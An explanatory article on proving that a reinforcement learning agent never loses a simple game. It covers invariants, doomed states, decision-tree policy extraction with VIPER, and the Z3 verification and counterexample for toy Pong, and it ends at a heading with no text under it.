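# Proving that a reinforcement learning agent never loses a simple game

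## What it means to prove that an agent never loses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After each decision the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to make its total reward as large as possible. Developers usually judge a game-playing agent by its average score over many games. Some researchers aim for a stronger result, a mathematical proof that the agent never loses, whatever the starting position and however long play continues. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) obtained such a proof, but only after a repair, for a toy version of Pong, the video game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball from getting past.

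### States, policies and the closed loop

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. In a ball game, it might be the positions of the ball and the paddle and the ball's velocity. At each step the agent picks an action, such as left, right or stay, and the environment moves to a new state. The dynamics are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and the action, or the range of possible next states if chance plays a part. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. It is usually a neural network, which is a long numerical formula whose coefficients come from training, or a decision tree, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no tests on the state.

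The policy and the dynamics form a closed loop. The policy picks an action, the dynamics turn it into a new state, and that state is the policy's next input. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) illustrates this with cruise control. An open-loop version holds the accelerator in one position, so the car slows on hills, while a closed-loop version measures the speed and corrects for the hill.

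The loop matters because each action changes the states that the agent will face later. A poor move may do no immediate harm but lose the game ten steps on. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) therefore separates step-wise checks, which examine one decision in isolation, from multi-step checks, which follow the loop through time. The claim that an agent never loses calls for a multi-step check.

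### The claim and what a proof of it needs

Write S₀ for the set of permitted starting states, L for the set of losing states, π for the policy and *f* for the dynamics. From a start s₀ the closed loop produces the states sₜ₊₁ = *f*(sₜ, π(sₜ)), one after another. The claim is then:

*for every s₀ in S₀ and every step t ≥ 0, the state sₜ is not in L.*

Marzari and colleagues use the same formula for a robot that must never collide with anything. One "every" in the formula covers starting positions that no tester tried, and the other removes any time limit. Researchers who work with uncertain physical systems often settle for less. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, defines its safe region as the states from which some policy can avoid failure with probability at least 1 − δ over T steps, where δ is a small number. This is much weaker than "never", but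 it is a sensible target for a robot that is still learning about its surroundings.

The claim is also what Landers and Doryab call a safety property, because it is only about avoiding something bad. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever win. A guarantee that something good eventually happens is a liveness property and takes a different argument.

A proof must specify a model of the dynamics, a set of starting states, a set of losing states, and a policy in a form that a person or program can check.

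The model of the game's dynamics is often the hardest part to get. Bastani and colleagues worked on toy Pong because they had no model of the real Atari game's dynamics. The guarantee also holds only for the model, so the proof no longer applies if the real ball bounces differently.

Choosing the starting states takes some judgment. If the set includes positions from which no agent could survive, the claim is false however well the agent plays, and if the set is very small, the guarantee covers very little. The losing states are easier to define in a simple game. They are the states in which the ball is at the bottom and the paddle is not under it.

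A neural network policy is a definite formula, so in principle it qualifies, but the number of cases to check is a problem. Each unit in a common type of network is either on or off, and Landers and Doryab put the worst-case complexity of checking one decision by a network of *n* units at 2ⁿ. For *t* decisions in a row, it becomes 2^(*t*·*n*). A small decision tree has far fewer cases.

### A ball, a paddle and five columns

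A game small enough to work through by hand shows how these ideas relate. A ball falls straight down one of five columns, one row per step. The paddle sits in the bottom row and on each step moves one column left or right, or stays still. The agent loses if the ball lands in a different column from the paddle. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes almost the same game, called Catch, on a grid of ten rows and five columns. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a version of Catch in which the ball returns to a random square at the top whenever it reaches the bottom, so play has no natural end.

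Three numbers describe a state: the ball's column, the paddle's column, and the number *h* of moves left before the ball lands. The paddle can cover at most *h* columns in *h* moves, so it can catch the ball exactly when the two are at most *h* columns apart. There are 25 ways to place a ball and a paddle in five columns. The distance between them is zero in 5 of these, one in 8, two in 6, three in 4 and four in 2. Adding the counts for distances up to *h* gives the number of placements from which the paddle can catch the ball, shown below for each *h*.

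| Moves left (*h*) | Placements where the paddle can still catch the ball | Placements where it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 23 | 2 |
| 2 | 19 | 6 |
| 1 | 13 | 12 |
| 0 | 5 | 20 |

The 20 failures at *h* = 0 are losing states, where the ball has landed and the paddle is elsewhere. The 2, 6 and 12 placements above them are doomed states, where the ball is still in the air and the agent has not yet lost, but no policy can avoid the loss.

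Researchers have several names for such states. Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019), in *A Learnable Safety Measure*, call them unviable and give the example of a spaceship hovering above the ground in gravity that strengthens as it sinks. The spaceship has five possible states. In states 1 to 3 it can stay up forever, and in state 5 it has crashed. In state 4 it has not crashed yet, but it will, whatever it does with its thrusters. In state 3 only one action avoids an eventual crash. Heim and colleagues count the safe actions in each state to measure the room for error. In the ball game, a paddle exactly *h* columns away from a falling ball is like the spaceship in state 3, because it has to step toward the ball now and on every move after that.

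A state from which failure is unavoidable can still earn a high reward. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) calls a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal event never follows. The paper uses a simplified gas turbine in which the agent controls the fuel and combustion produces a "humming" that can damage the machine. More fuel raises the reward, humming lowers it, and any reward below −1 counts as fatal. By the paper's equations, a turbine with fuel at 0.9 and humming at 1 earns a reward of about 3.2, close to the maximum of about 3.6. But each step multiplies the humming by twice the new fuel level, and the agent can lower the fuel by only 0.05 at a time. Even if it cuts the fuel by that much at every step, the humming climbs to 8.9 on the sixth step and the reward drops to about −1.65, and cutting more slowly does not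 prevent a fatal reward.

### Finding the doomed states by working backward

In the ball game, simple arithmetic about distances was enough to find the doomed states. In general, a computer can find them by working backward from the losing states. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) sets out the standard procedure for finite games. It starts with the set of losing states and adds every state in which all of the agent's actions lead into the set. Where an opponent or chance determines the next state, it adds the current state if at least one possible outcome is in the set. It repeats these steps until a round adds nothing, which takes time polynomial in the size of the game. The result also gives the agent a winning policy, which is to choose actions that keep it outside the final set whenever it starts outside. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) instead starts with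 all state-action pairs that do not fail immediately, and removes those that lead out of the surviving states until no such pairs remain.

For a single falling ball, the procedure adds 12 states in its first round, 6 in its second and 2 in its third, matching the table. Now suppose that play continues after a catch, and each new ball appears immediately, in any of the five columns, with the paddle still where it caught the last one.

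Suppose the balls fall from height 3. If the paddle has just made a catch in column 1, the next ball may appear in column 5, four columns away with three moves left. A catch in column 1 is therefore a doomed state, and by symmetry so is one in column 5. The agent must catch a ball falling in column 1 or 5 to survive, so every state with the ball in either column is also doomed. Any catch may be followed by a ball in column 1, so the remaining states join the doomed set too. All 100 states are then in the set, and no policy can guarantee never losing this game. If the columns are chosen at random, two consecutive balls fall at opposite edges with probability 2/25, so this eventually happens.

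The problem disappears if the balls drop from height 4. No column is more than four away from any other, so every new ball is within reach. The calculation then stops with 20 losing states, 20 doomed ones and 85 from which the agent can play forever without losing. In a game with *w* columns, the drop height must be at least *w* − 1, which the ten-row grid of Catch easily satisfies.

People often discover conditions of this kind only when they attempt the proof. In *Principles of Safe Autonomy*, a lecture course at the University of Illinois, Mitra (2026) analyzes a simple model of automatic emergency braking and finds that the proof works only if the sensing distance exceeds the initial speed squared, divided by the braking rate. Mitra considers discovering such assumptions a valuable side effect of verification.

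### A bad policy and an unwinnable game

In the height-4 game, an agent that stays still for the first move of every fall and then chases the ball can lose. If the ball starts in column 1 and the paddle in column 5, the agent has three moves left after the first to cover four columns. The paddle moves to columns 4, 3 and 2, and the ball lands in column 1. This is a counterexample, meaning a specific starting state and run in which the property fails, and anyone can check it by replaying the run.

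This agent wastes a move, which in effect turns the height-4 game into the height-3 game. From a random placement, it catches the first ball 23 times in 25, exactly as often as the best possible agent in the height-3 game. Only the height-4 agent is at fault, because only its game allows a better policy. In *Debugging a Policy*, Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022) built a testing framework on this distinction. They count a failure as a bug only if some other policy would have done better, so a tester who finds a failure still has to find out whether it was avoidable. This is hard in a large planning problem, so they approximate the answer with upper and lower bounds. The backward calculation gives the exact answer in a game as small as this one.

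It also locates the mistake. The agent misses the ball on the fourth move, but it lost the game on the first, when it moved from a winnable state into a doomed one. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) calls such a state and action critical.

### Invariants and certificates

Another policy steps toward the ball's column at every move and stays put once it is there. To prove that it never loses from height 4, let I be the set of 85 states in which the ball and paddle are at most *h* columns apart, where *h* is the ball's height. Every starting placement is in I, because no two columns are more than four apart. No losing state is in I, because any state in I with *h* = 0 has the ball and paddle in the same column, which is a catch. The closed loop also never leaves I, because each move as the ball falls reduces *h* by one and reduces the distance by one unless it is already zero. After a catch,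 a new ball appears at *h* = 4, where every placement is in I.

An invariant is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. If the set contains all the starting states and none of the losing ones, the agent never loses. Mitra, who calls such a set an inductive invariant, proves this by induction on the number of steps. The state at step 0 is in the set, and if the state at step *k* is in the set, then so is the state at step *k* + 1. A finite check can therefore cover play of unlimited length. In the ball game, the check covers 80 falling positions with one successor each, and 5 catches with five possible new balls each.

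The set I is also a certificate, an object that someone can check to establish the property for every case the model covers. The checker does not need to know how the agent learned to play or who found the set. Checking a certificate is usually much easier than finding one, which may take a great deal of ingenuity or computing time.

A usable invariant must leave out the doomed states as well as the losing ones. The set of all 105 states in which the agent has not lost fails the check because 20 of them are doomed, and from a doomed state the loop eventually enters a losing one. The chasing agent never gets into a doomed state, but the check covers every state in the set. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) likewise explains that telling a controller to avoid failure at each step is insufficient, because the controller may reach a state where it can no longer follow that rule. The largest safe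 set, which leaves out only the losing and doomed states, is called the viability kernel.

### Sound and complete methods

In a finite game, a program can follow every possible run from every starting state, as Mitra describes, and either find a loss or establish that there is none. This method is sound, meaning that it never declares an unsafe policy safe. It is also complete, meaning that it proves the property whenever it is true and refutes it whenever it is false. When positions and speeds vary continuously, there are infinitely many states, and computing exactly which ones the loop can reach may be infeasible. Many methods then compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. If this set contains no losing state, the agent is safe. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, since the loop may never reach the losing states in the set.

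The ball game can show how that happens. Suppose a program records, for each height, only the range of columns the ball may be in and the range the paddle may be in. Both ranges run from 1 to 5 at the start, after one step by the chasing agent, and when the ball lands. These ranges allow the ball to be in column 1 with the paddle in column 5, so the program cannot rule out a loss, even though the agent never loses. The program has discarded the relation between the two positions, on which the whole proof depends. Landers and Doryab describe the same weakness in interval methods for neural networks, which track a range for each quantity separately. Such methods are sound, but they gain speed by giving up completeness, so they sometimes fail to prove true statements.

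### Why a high average reward is a different claim

Training pushes up the expected total of the rewards, and a total allows many good outcomes to make up for one disaster. Hans and colleagues point out that an optimal policy, in the usual sense of the word, is not necessarily a safe one. To train a backup controller for their turbine they therefore changed the quantity to maximise. In place of the sum of future rewards they used the smallest reward still to come:

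Q(s, a) = min over s′ of min[ R(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ].

Here s′ ranges over the states that may follow action *a* in state *s*, and R is the reward for that transition. The value of a state is the worst single reward the agent could receive from there if it plays as cautiously as possible. High rewards on other steps don't raise this value. A state is doomed if its value is below the fatal threshold, so the equation is closely related to the backward calculation.

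An average over test games is also limited to the games that were played. The decision tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted for toy Pong earned the maximum reward in testing, but their verifier found a starting state from which the tree could miss the ball.

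## Turning a trained network into a decision tree that can be checked

Bastani and colleagues copied the behavior of the neural network that learned toy Pong into a decision tree of 31 nodes, then ran their verifier on the tree instead of the network. They called the copying method VIPER, short for Verifiability via Iterative Policy Extraction. The network being copied is the teacher network, which their paper calls the oracle.

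### Boxes of states with one action each

Each test in such a tree checks a single quantity, for example whether the ball's horizontal position is at most 12. The answers lead to a leaf, which names an action. Each test along the path puts an upper or lower limit on one quantity, so the states that reach a given leaf form a box, with a range for each quantity. The policy picks the same action everywhere in the box.

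A program can follow infinitely many states through the closed loop at once. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) begins with a box of starting states and cuts it along the borders of the leaves, which gives at most L pieces for a tree with L leaves. The action is fixed within each piece, so the dynamics alone determine where the piece goes next. The program encloses the result in a new box, checks it for losing states and repeats this for the next step. The overlap of two boxes is itself a box, so the cuts are exact and any over-approximation comes from the dynamics.

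A network made of on-off units also divides the states into regions, but there can be exponentially many of them, and their borders are usually slanted. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) found that the time a verifier took to answer random questions about single decisions rose steeply with the size of the network.

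Trees can also be hard to check because the number of pieces can multiply at every step, although a small tree is much easier to work with. König and colleagues tested their verifier on CartPole, a standard task in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced. They wanted proofs covering 200 steps, but the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of their 48 runs, and none reached step 200.

The minimum size of a tree depends on what it can test. In the five-column ball game, the chasing policy steps toward the ball's column and then stays there. A tree that can test the difference between the ball's column and the paddle's column needs three leaves to represent this policy. A tree that can test only each column separately needs 13: one for each of the five placements with the ball directly above the paddle, four for the placements with the ball to the left, and four for those with the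 ball to the right. With *w* columns, it needs 3*w* − 2. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, ran into the same problem with teams of simulated drones. Trees fitted to the drones' raw observations matched the teacher's action 78.2% of the time, which rose to 97.9% when they supplied hand-designed quantities such as the distance to the nearest target.

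### Why recordings of good play are not enough

One way to copy a policy is to record the teacher's games and fit a tree to the recorded states and actions, a method called behavior cloning. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why this tends to fail. The copy learns from states that the teacher reached, but when it plays, its own moves determine which states it faces. A good Pong player usually gets under the ball early, so its recordings contain few positions with the ball low and the paddle far away. One mistake can put the copy in such a position, where it has few examples to guide it and is likely to make another mistake.

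Suppose the copy disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the states that the teacher visits, and that each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the copy's expected total penalty can exceed the teacher's by as much as T²ε. This is roughly because the copy has a chance ε of making its first mistake at each of T steps, and that mistake can affect up to T steps of play. With one error per 1,000 states and a game of 250 steps, the bound is 62.5, compared with 0.25 if errors did not compound. Ross and colleagues note that in some problems the extra penalty does grow with the square of T.

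Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The copy plays, the teacher gives the action it would take in every state the copy reaches, and the next copy learns from all the data gathered so far. Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 small policies by imitation and found that DAgger beat behavior cloning on both simple control tasks and simulated robots.

### The VIPER cycle

VIPER is a version of DAgger adapted to trees:

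1. The teacher plays a batch of games, and the program records each state with the teacher's action.
2. The program draws a training set from the record, favoring states in which the choice of action matters most.
3. A standard tree-fitting algorithm, CART, fits a decision tree to this training set.
4. The tree plays a batch of games. The program records the states it reaches, labels each with the action the teacher would have taken, and adds them to the earlier data.
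5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and the program keeps the tree that performs best in validation.

For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of 10 games each. The teacher plays only in the first round. Ross and colleagues also allowed the teacher to make some moves in later rounds, but reported that limiting it to the first round often works best. In a later reimplementation of VIPER, published on the Safe RL Team's website, both this limit and the preference for important states improved the result.

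### Which states matter

The weight of a state in step 2 is

weight(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a).

V(s) is the total reward if the teacher plays from state s onward. Q(s, a) is the total if the agent takes action a first and the teacher plays from then on. Q here is the ordinary sum of rewards, not the worst-case version used for the gas turbine. The weight is therefore the most reward the agent could lose by taking a single wrong action.

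In the ball game with drop height 4, suppose the agent earns one point per catch, the game ends at the first miss, and 30 balls remain, including the one in the air. Here are three states with three moves left before the ball lands:

| Ball's column | Paddle's column | Q(left) | Q(stay) | Q(right) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

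In the first state, any action but a step left loses the game. In the second, the paddle can step aside and still get back in time, and in the third the game is lost whatever the paddle does, so the choice of action makes no difference in either. VIPER draws training examples in proportion to their weight, so the tree can use its few leaves for states like the first.

Stepping aside in the second state is harmless only if the agent plays well afterward. Suppose the tree steps right to column 4 and then to column 5. It now needs two moves but has only one left. The state in between, with the paddle in column 4 and two moves left, has a weight of 30. The weighting depends on letting the tree play, because the program records that state if the tree reaches it in its own games, and the next tree can then learn from it.

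Some teachers, including the one for toy Pong, provide a probability for each action but no Q. Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability in place of Q. If the teacher's most likely action has probability 0.98 and its least likely one 0.01, the weight is about 4.6. If the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3, it is about 0.3. This method uses the teacher's confidence to estimate how much the choice of action matters, which is reasonable only if the teacher is most confident where mistakes do the most harm.

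### What the theorem covers

Let J(π) be the expected total cost of a policy π, which for Bastani and colleagues is simply minus its expected total reward. Let π\* be the teacher and π̂ the best copy found in N rounds. For DAgger, Ross and colleagues proved that

J(π̂) ≤ J(π\*) + *u*·T·ε_N + O(1).

Here ε_N is the training error of the best available policy, averaged over the states visited in all the rounds, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can worsen the result if the teacher takes over afterward. *u* is small if the teacher can always recover quickly, but it can be as large as T if one mistake ends the game, in which case the bound again grows with the square of the game's length.

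Theorem 2.2 of Bastani and colleagues concerns Q-DAgger, which is DAgger with the weights added:

J(π̂) ≤ J(π\*) + T·ε_N + Õ(1).

With probability at least 1 − δ, given enough rounds, the copy's expected reward falls short of the teacher's by at most T times the weighted training error ε_N, plus a term that grows very slowly if at all. The state weights inside ε_N take the place of the factor *u*, so harmless errors no longer count as if they were fatal. For example, suppose a copy differs from the teacher on 2% of steps, all harmlessly, in a 250-step game where one mistake can lose everything. Leaving aside the small final terms, DAgger's bound allows a loss of 250 × 250 × 0.02 = 1,250, which is more than the whole game is worth, while the weighted bound allows no loss.

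Bastani and colleagues also give an example in which the copy that disagrees with the teacher less often scores worse. The teacher walks left along a corridor and, just before the end, turns off to collect a prize worth T points. One copy always goes left, misses the turn and earns nothing. Another always goes right and collects a prize worth slightly less than T at the other end. With T = 300, the first copy differs from the teacher on a single step and scores 0, while the second differs on nearly every step and scores more than 299.

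The theorem is about expected reward, so it cannot show that a copy never loses. It also does not cover decision trees, because the proof requires a learning method with guarantees that are available for convex loss functions, and their loss is not convex. Bastani and colleagues say they rely on a heuristic for trees.

König and colleagues could not prove that any of six CartPole policies was safe for 200 steps, even though all six had nearly perfect average scores. Three were VIPER trees and three were trained by another method. One of the VIPER trees failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, too few to noticeably lower its average score.

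### Tree sizes and scores in 2018

The weighting made the trees much smaller on Atari Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. For a perfect 21, VIPER needed 769 nodes and DAgger 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 and DAgger 3,459, so VIPER's tree had to be about six times larger to gain the last point. CartPole was far easier, and a tree with one test and two leaves earned the maximum reward.

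The weighting seems to matter less when the tree must be very small. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) found that small VIPER trees performed about as well as trees from a simpler method resembling DAgger.

Bastani and colleagues also copied a network that controlled the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, into a decision tree. The tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, which is 96% of the network's 4,189. They reported no proof about this tree.

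### A proof about the copy

The tree and the network it copies are different policies, so a proof that the tree never loses does not show that the network never loses. A counterexample for the tree may not apply to the network either. The one that Bastani and colleagues found for their toy Pong tree did not affect the original network, though they had no way of knowing whether the network had others. The guarantee is useful if the tree replaces the network in actual play, but then any performance lost in copying is also lost in play.

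Farooq and Iqbal wanted to keep their networks. They copied each drone's policy into a tree with about 1,800 tests and used a program called a model checker to calculate probabilities for the trees, including a 0.3% chance of a collision. They then simulated the original networks and got results within 0.6 percentage points of the calculated probabilities. The simulations are good evidence that the networks behave like the trees on average, but they are not a proof. A network that differs from its tree on 2.1% of decisions differs about four times in 200 decisions, and the method doesn't rule out a collision caused by one of those differences.

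### Has the loss of performance shrunk?

Kohler and colleagues found that small policies almost always matched their teachers on simple classic control problems. On simulated robots and Atari games, the small policies did worse than their teachers on average. None of them solved Seaquest, an Atari game whose state has 180 numbers even after software has reduced the image to a list of objects. Trees tended to do best on the Atari games and small networks on classic control.

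Results on the half-cheetah task suggest that both decision trees and the networks they copy have improved. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied a much stronger network into a tree with at most 1,024 leaves. Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, trained policies as logic circuits, which matched ordinary networks on four of five robot tasks, all except the half-cheetah.

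| Half-cheetah policy | Its reward | Network's reward | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, Bastani and colleagues (2018) | 4,014 | 4,189 | 96% |
| Tree, Ringer and Tokic (2026) | 5,023 | 8,898 | 56% |
| Circuit, Kresse and Lampert (2025) | about 7,500 | about 11,500 | 65% |

The experimental setups differ, so the rewards are only roughly comparable, but the 2026 tree earned more than the 2018 tree with about a fifth of the nodes. It was also much further behind its teacher than the 2018 tree was. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the limit on leaves caused this gap. Their tree for Walker2d, a walking robot, earned 1,815 while its teacher earned 3,917. On several easier tasks, tree and teacher earned nearly the same reward.

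Marton and colleagues avoid the copying step by training the tree directly with SYMPOL, whose trees average about 50 nodes. On Pendulum, where rewards are negative and closer to zero is better, a network scored −191, the SYMPOL tree −323, and the better of two sizes of copied tree −854. On LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the SYMPOL tree scored −57, which was better than the copies but far below the network's 241. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) instead searches for small trees using a model of the environment, which a proof also needs.

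Other researchers write policies as short programs. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) searches for programs that behave like a neural teacher and uses them to drive a simulated racing car. Some methods train a smooth approximation of a program and convert it into a real one at the end, which can lower performance. *DiPRL* (2026) addresses this by pushing the policy toward a definite program during training, and reports performance comparable to neural networks. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), a language model improves programs over many generations, but their average reward remains below that of neural networks.

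Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) use no teacher in *Code to Control*. A language model writes a Python program and revises it based on how it played. On three of six Atari games, the best programs outscored a network trained for 20 million steps. The network did better on the other three, including Pong. The Pong program aimed for where the ball would be five steps later, and its best score was 18, which means it still conceded three points. Ahmed and colleagues did not attempt any safety proofs.

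Retraining a tree to make it easier to verify can make it perform worse. König and colleagues retrained trees on the states from which verification had failed. On CartPole, the average number of steps they could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average reward fell from 496 to 423. They think the reward fell partly because the retraining games stopped at step 200, while the reward counts 500 steps. On MountainCarContinuous, in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the average reward rose from 84 to 92. In 53 of 60 runs, they proved that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps from every permitted start.

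## The proof for toy Pong, its counterexample and its repair

Bastani and colleagues checked their 31-node tree in toy Pong, a game whose physics they could write down exactly. A ball bounces around a rectangular screen while the agent slides a paddle along the bottom edge. A wall at the top replaces the opponent. There is no friction, and the ball keeps its speed when it bounces. The game ends when the ball reaches the bottom edge at a point the paddle does not cover.

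Toy Pong has no opponent, so the agent's only goal is to keep the ball in play for as long as possible. An agent that never loses therefore earns the highest possible reward.

### The game in numbers

Five numbers describe a state: the ball's horizontal position *x* and height *y*, its horizontal and vertical velocities *v*ₓ and *v*ᵧ, and the position *x*ₚ of the paddle's center. At each step the agent moves the paddle left, moves it right or leaves it where it is. Bastani and colleagues chose these parameters:

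| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Width of the screen | 30 |
| Height of the screen | 20 |
| Lowest vertical speed of the ball | 1 per step |
| Highest speed of the ball in each direction | 2 per step |
| Half the length of the paddle | 4 |

Suppose the ball is at *x* = 28 and height 12, moving right and down at 1.5 units per step in each direction. It lands eight steps later. In that time it travels 12 units sideways, which would take it to 40, but the wall at 30 sends it back to 20. The agent survives if the paddle's center is between 16 and 24 when the ball lands.

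A state is losing if *y* = 0 and the ball is 4 or more units from the paddle's center. The ball must start in the upper half of the screen, at a height between 10 and 20. This excludes starting states in which the agent cannot avoid losing because the ball is just above the bottom and the paddle is far away.

All five quantities vary continuously, so a program cannot check toy Pong state by state, as it could the five-column game.

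### From one fall to endless play

Play can go on forever, but a solver can check only a fixed number of steps. Bastani and colleagues therefore set out to prove a more limited claim, that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps.

The bound of 40 steps is the time the slowest ball, moving 1 unit of height per step, takes to travel the 2 × 20 = 40 units from the top of the screen to the bottom and back. In general, the bound is 2 × height ÷ lowest vertical speed, rounded up to a whole number. Without a lowest vertical speed there would be no bound, because a ball could bounce almost horizontally between the side walls for any length of time.

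Forty steps is more than the claim needs, because a ball that leaves the upper half at the lowest speed takes about 20 steps to fall 10 units and climb 10. The extra steps only give the solver more work, but too low a bound would make slow balls look like missed ones.

In this form, the claim is trivially true for many starts. A ball at height 15 that falls 1 unit per step is still in the upper half one step later. Bastani and colleagues simplified the check in a way that removes these cases. They considered only balls that start in the upper half moving down, and asked whether each of them is moving up within 40 steps. If the answer is always yes, endless play follows:

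1. The ball is in the upper half, moving down. By the check, it is moving up within 40 steps.
2. Only the paddle can turn a falling ball upward, so the agent has caught the ball.
3. The ball rises. The side walls affect only its horizontal motion, so it reaches the top and turns around there, with its vertical speed unchanged.
4. The ball is again in the upper half, moving down, so step 1 applies again.

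Step 4 works because the starting set allows any paddle position. If the solver had checked only starts with the paddle in the center, the argument would fail after the first catch, when the paddle might be anywhere.

A miss would break the argument at step 1, because the game ends and the ball never moves up again, so the run fails the check. If the agent catches the ball, the ball is always moving up in time. The check therefore fails exactly when there is a permitted start from which the agent misses the ball on its first fall.

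Bastani and colleagues call their claim an inductive invariant, although the ball leaves the upper half on every fall. An invariant in the strict sense would also include all the states that the loop passes through before the ball returns. The proof needs only a simple box of starting states, not a description of this larger set or a relation between ball, paddle and time left like the one behind the five-column proof. However, the solver has to follow the loop for up to 40 steps instead of one.

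The method requires a game that keeps returning to the same kind of situation, and Bastani and colleagues had no argument that the pole-balancing task CartPole does this. They checked only its first ten steps, from starting states with all four quantities within 0.05 of zero, and they replaced the true physics with a linear approximation. The solver confirmed in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up for those ten steps, a much weaker guarantee than the one for toy Pong.

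### Turning the game into a formula

Bastani and colleagues used Z3, an SMT solver. An SMT solver takes a formula made of equations and inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not", and decides whether any values of the unknowns make the formula true. This is much easier if the equations and inequalities are linear, meaning that they add unknowns and multiply them by fixed numbers but never multiply or divide one unknown by another.

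Toy Pong meets this condition if the ball moves one step at a time. Away from the walls, its next horizontal position is *x* + *v*ₓ and its next height is *y* + *v*ᵧ. Predicting the landing point in a single calculation requires dividing the height by the vertical speed, which is not linear.

A bounce can be linear too. If *x* + *v*ₓ is greater than 30, the ball would go through the right wall, so its next position is 60 − (*x* + *v*ₓ) and its horizontal velocity changes sign. A ball at 29 moving right at 2 units per step is at 29 again one step later, moving left.

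The tree adds more cases, because each leaf covers a box of states and moves the paddle by a fixed amount. Each combination of a leaf and a physical situation, such as a bounce off the left wall, defines a piece of the state space where a single linear rule gives the next state. A 31-node tree has 15 tests and 16 leaves. There are three horizontal situations (left wall, right wall or neither) and four vertical ones (top wall, catch, miss or none of these), so there are at most 16 × 12 = 192 pieces.

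The formula contains a separate copy of the state for each step, from s₀ to s₄₀, which makes 41 × 5 = 205 unknown numbers. Write Sᵢ for the pieces and *f*ᵢ for their rules. For each step *t*, let φₜ be the condition that the game follows its rules:

*for every piece i, if sₜ₋₁ is in Sᵢ, then sₜ = fᵢ(sₜ₋₁).*

Let ψₜ be the condition that the ball is in the upper half at step *t*. The claim is then:

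*if φ₁ and … and φ₄₀ and ψ₀, then ψ₁ or … or ψ₄₀.*

Z3 searches for values that make a formula true. To prove that the claim always holds, one therefore gives Z3 the claim's negation:

*φ₁ and … and φ₄₀ and ψ₀ and not ψ₁ and … and not ψ₄₀.*

Values that satisfy this formula describe a run that obeys all the rules and starts in the upper half, but does not return there within 40 steps. The simplified check also requires the ball to be falling at the start, and its condition for the later steps is that the ball is moving up.

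### Why "unsatisfiable" amounts to a proof

If Z3 finds values that satisfy the negated claim, they are a counterexample. If Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", no such values exist. Z3 can establish this without trying all of the infinitely many possible values because it works with the inequalities directly.

For example, a ball in the upper half can reach the bottom within four steps only if its height and velocity satisfy *y* ≥ 10, *v*ᵧ ≥ −2 and *y* + 4*v*ᵧ ≤ 0. But the first two inequalities give *y* + 4*v*ᵧ ≥ 10 − 8 = 2, which contradicts the third. This argument covers every starting height and velocity, including the values a tester would skip. Whenever a finite set of linear inequalities has no solution, some combination of them produces a contradiction like this one.

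The full formula is harder because a different piece can apply at each step. With 16 leaves and 40 steps, there are 16⁴⁰ possible sequences of leaves, or about 10⁴⁸. When some choices lead to a contradiction, a solver like Z3 finds the few responsible and discards every sequence that contains that combination, so it doesn't have to check the sequences one at a time. The calculation above, for example, eliminates all the runs in which the ball lands within four steps, whatever the paddle does.

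This check is sound and complete for the model. It uses no over-approximation, so any run that satisfies the formula contains a real miss. Given enough time and memory, Z3 always determines whether the formula is satisfiable.

### The miss near the edge

The teacher network for toy Pong had 600 neurons, according to Bastani and colleagues' slides on the work. A game stops after 250 steps, and the maximum score is 250. The network averaged 250 over 50 games, so it never missed the ball in them. The tree also played perfectly.

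Z3 nevertheless found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen (the right edge in the slides' example), the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball.

A decision tree can easily behave like this because it has no memory and picks its action from the current state alone. Suppose, in an invented example, that the tree moves the paddle right if its center is at 27 or less and left otherwise, and that each move covers 6 units. A paddle at 24 moves to 30, then back to 24, and keeps alternating until the ball enters another box. If the ball lands at 28.2, the paddle catches it when it is at 30 but misses it by 0.2 when it is at 24. The paddle might still catch most balls that land near the edge, which could hide the flaw in testing.

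### Two ways to remove the counterexample

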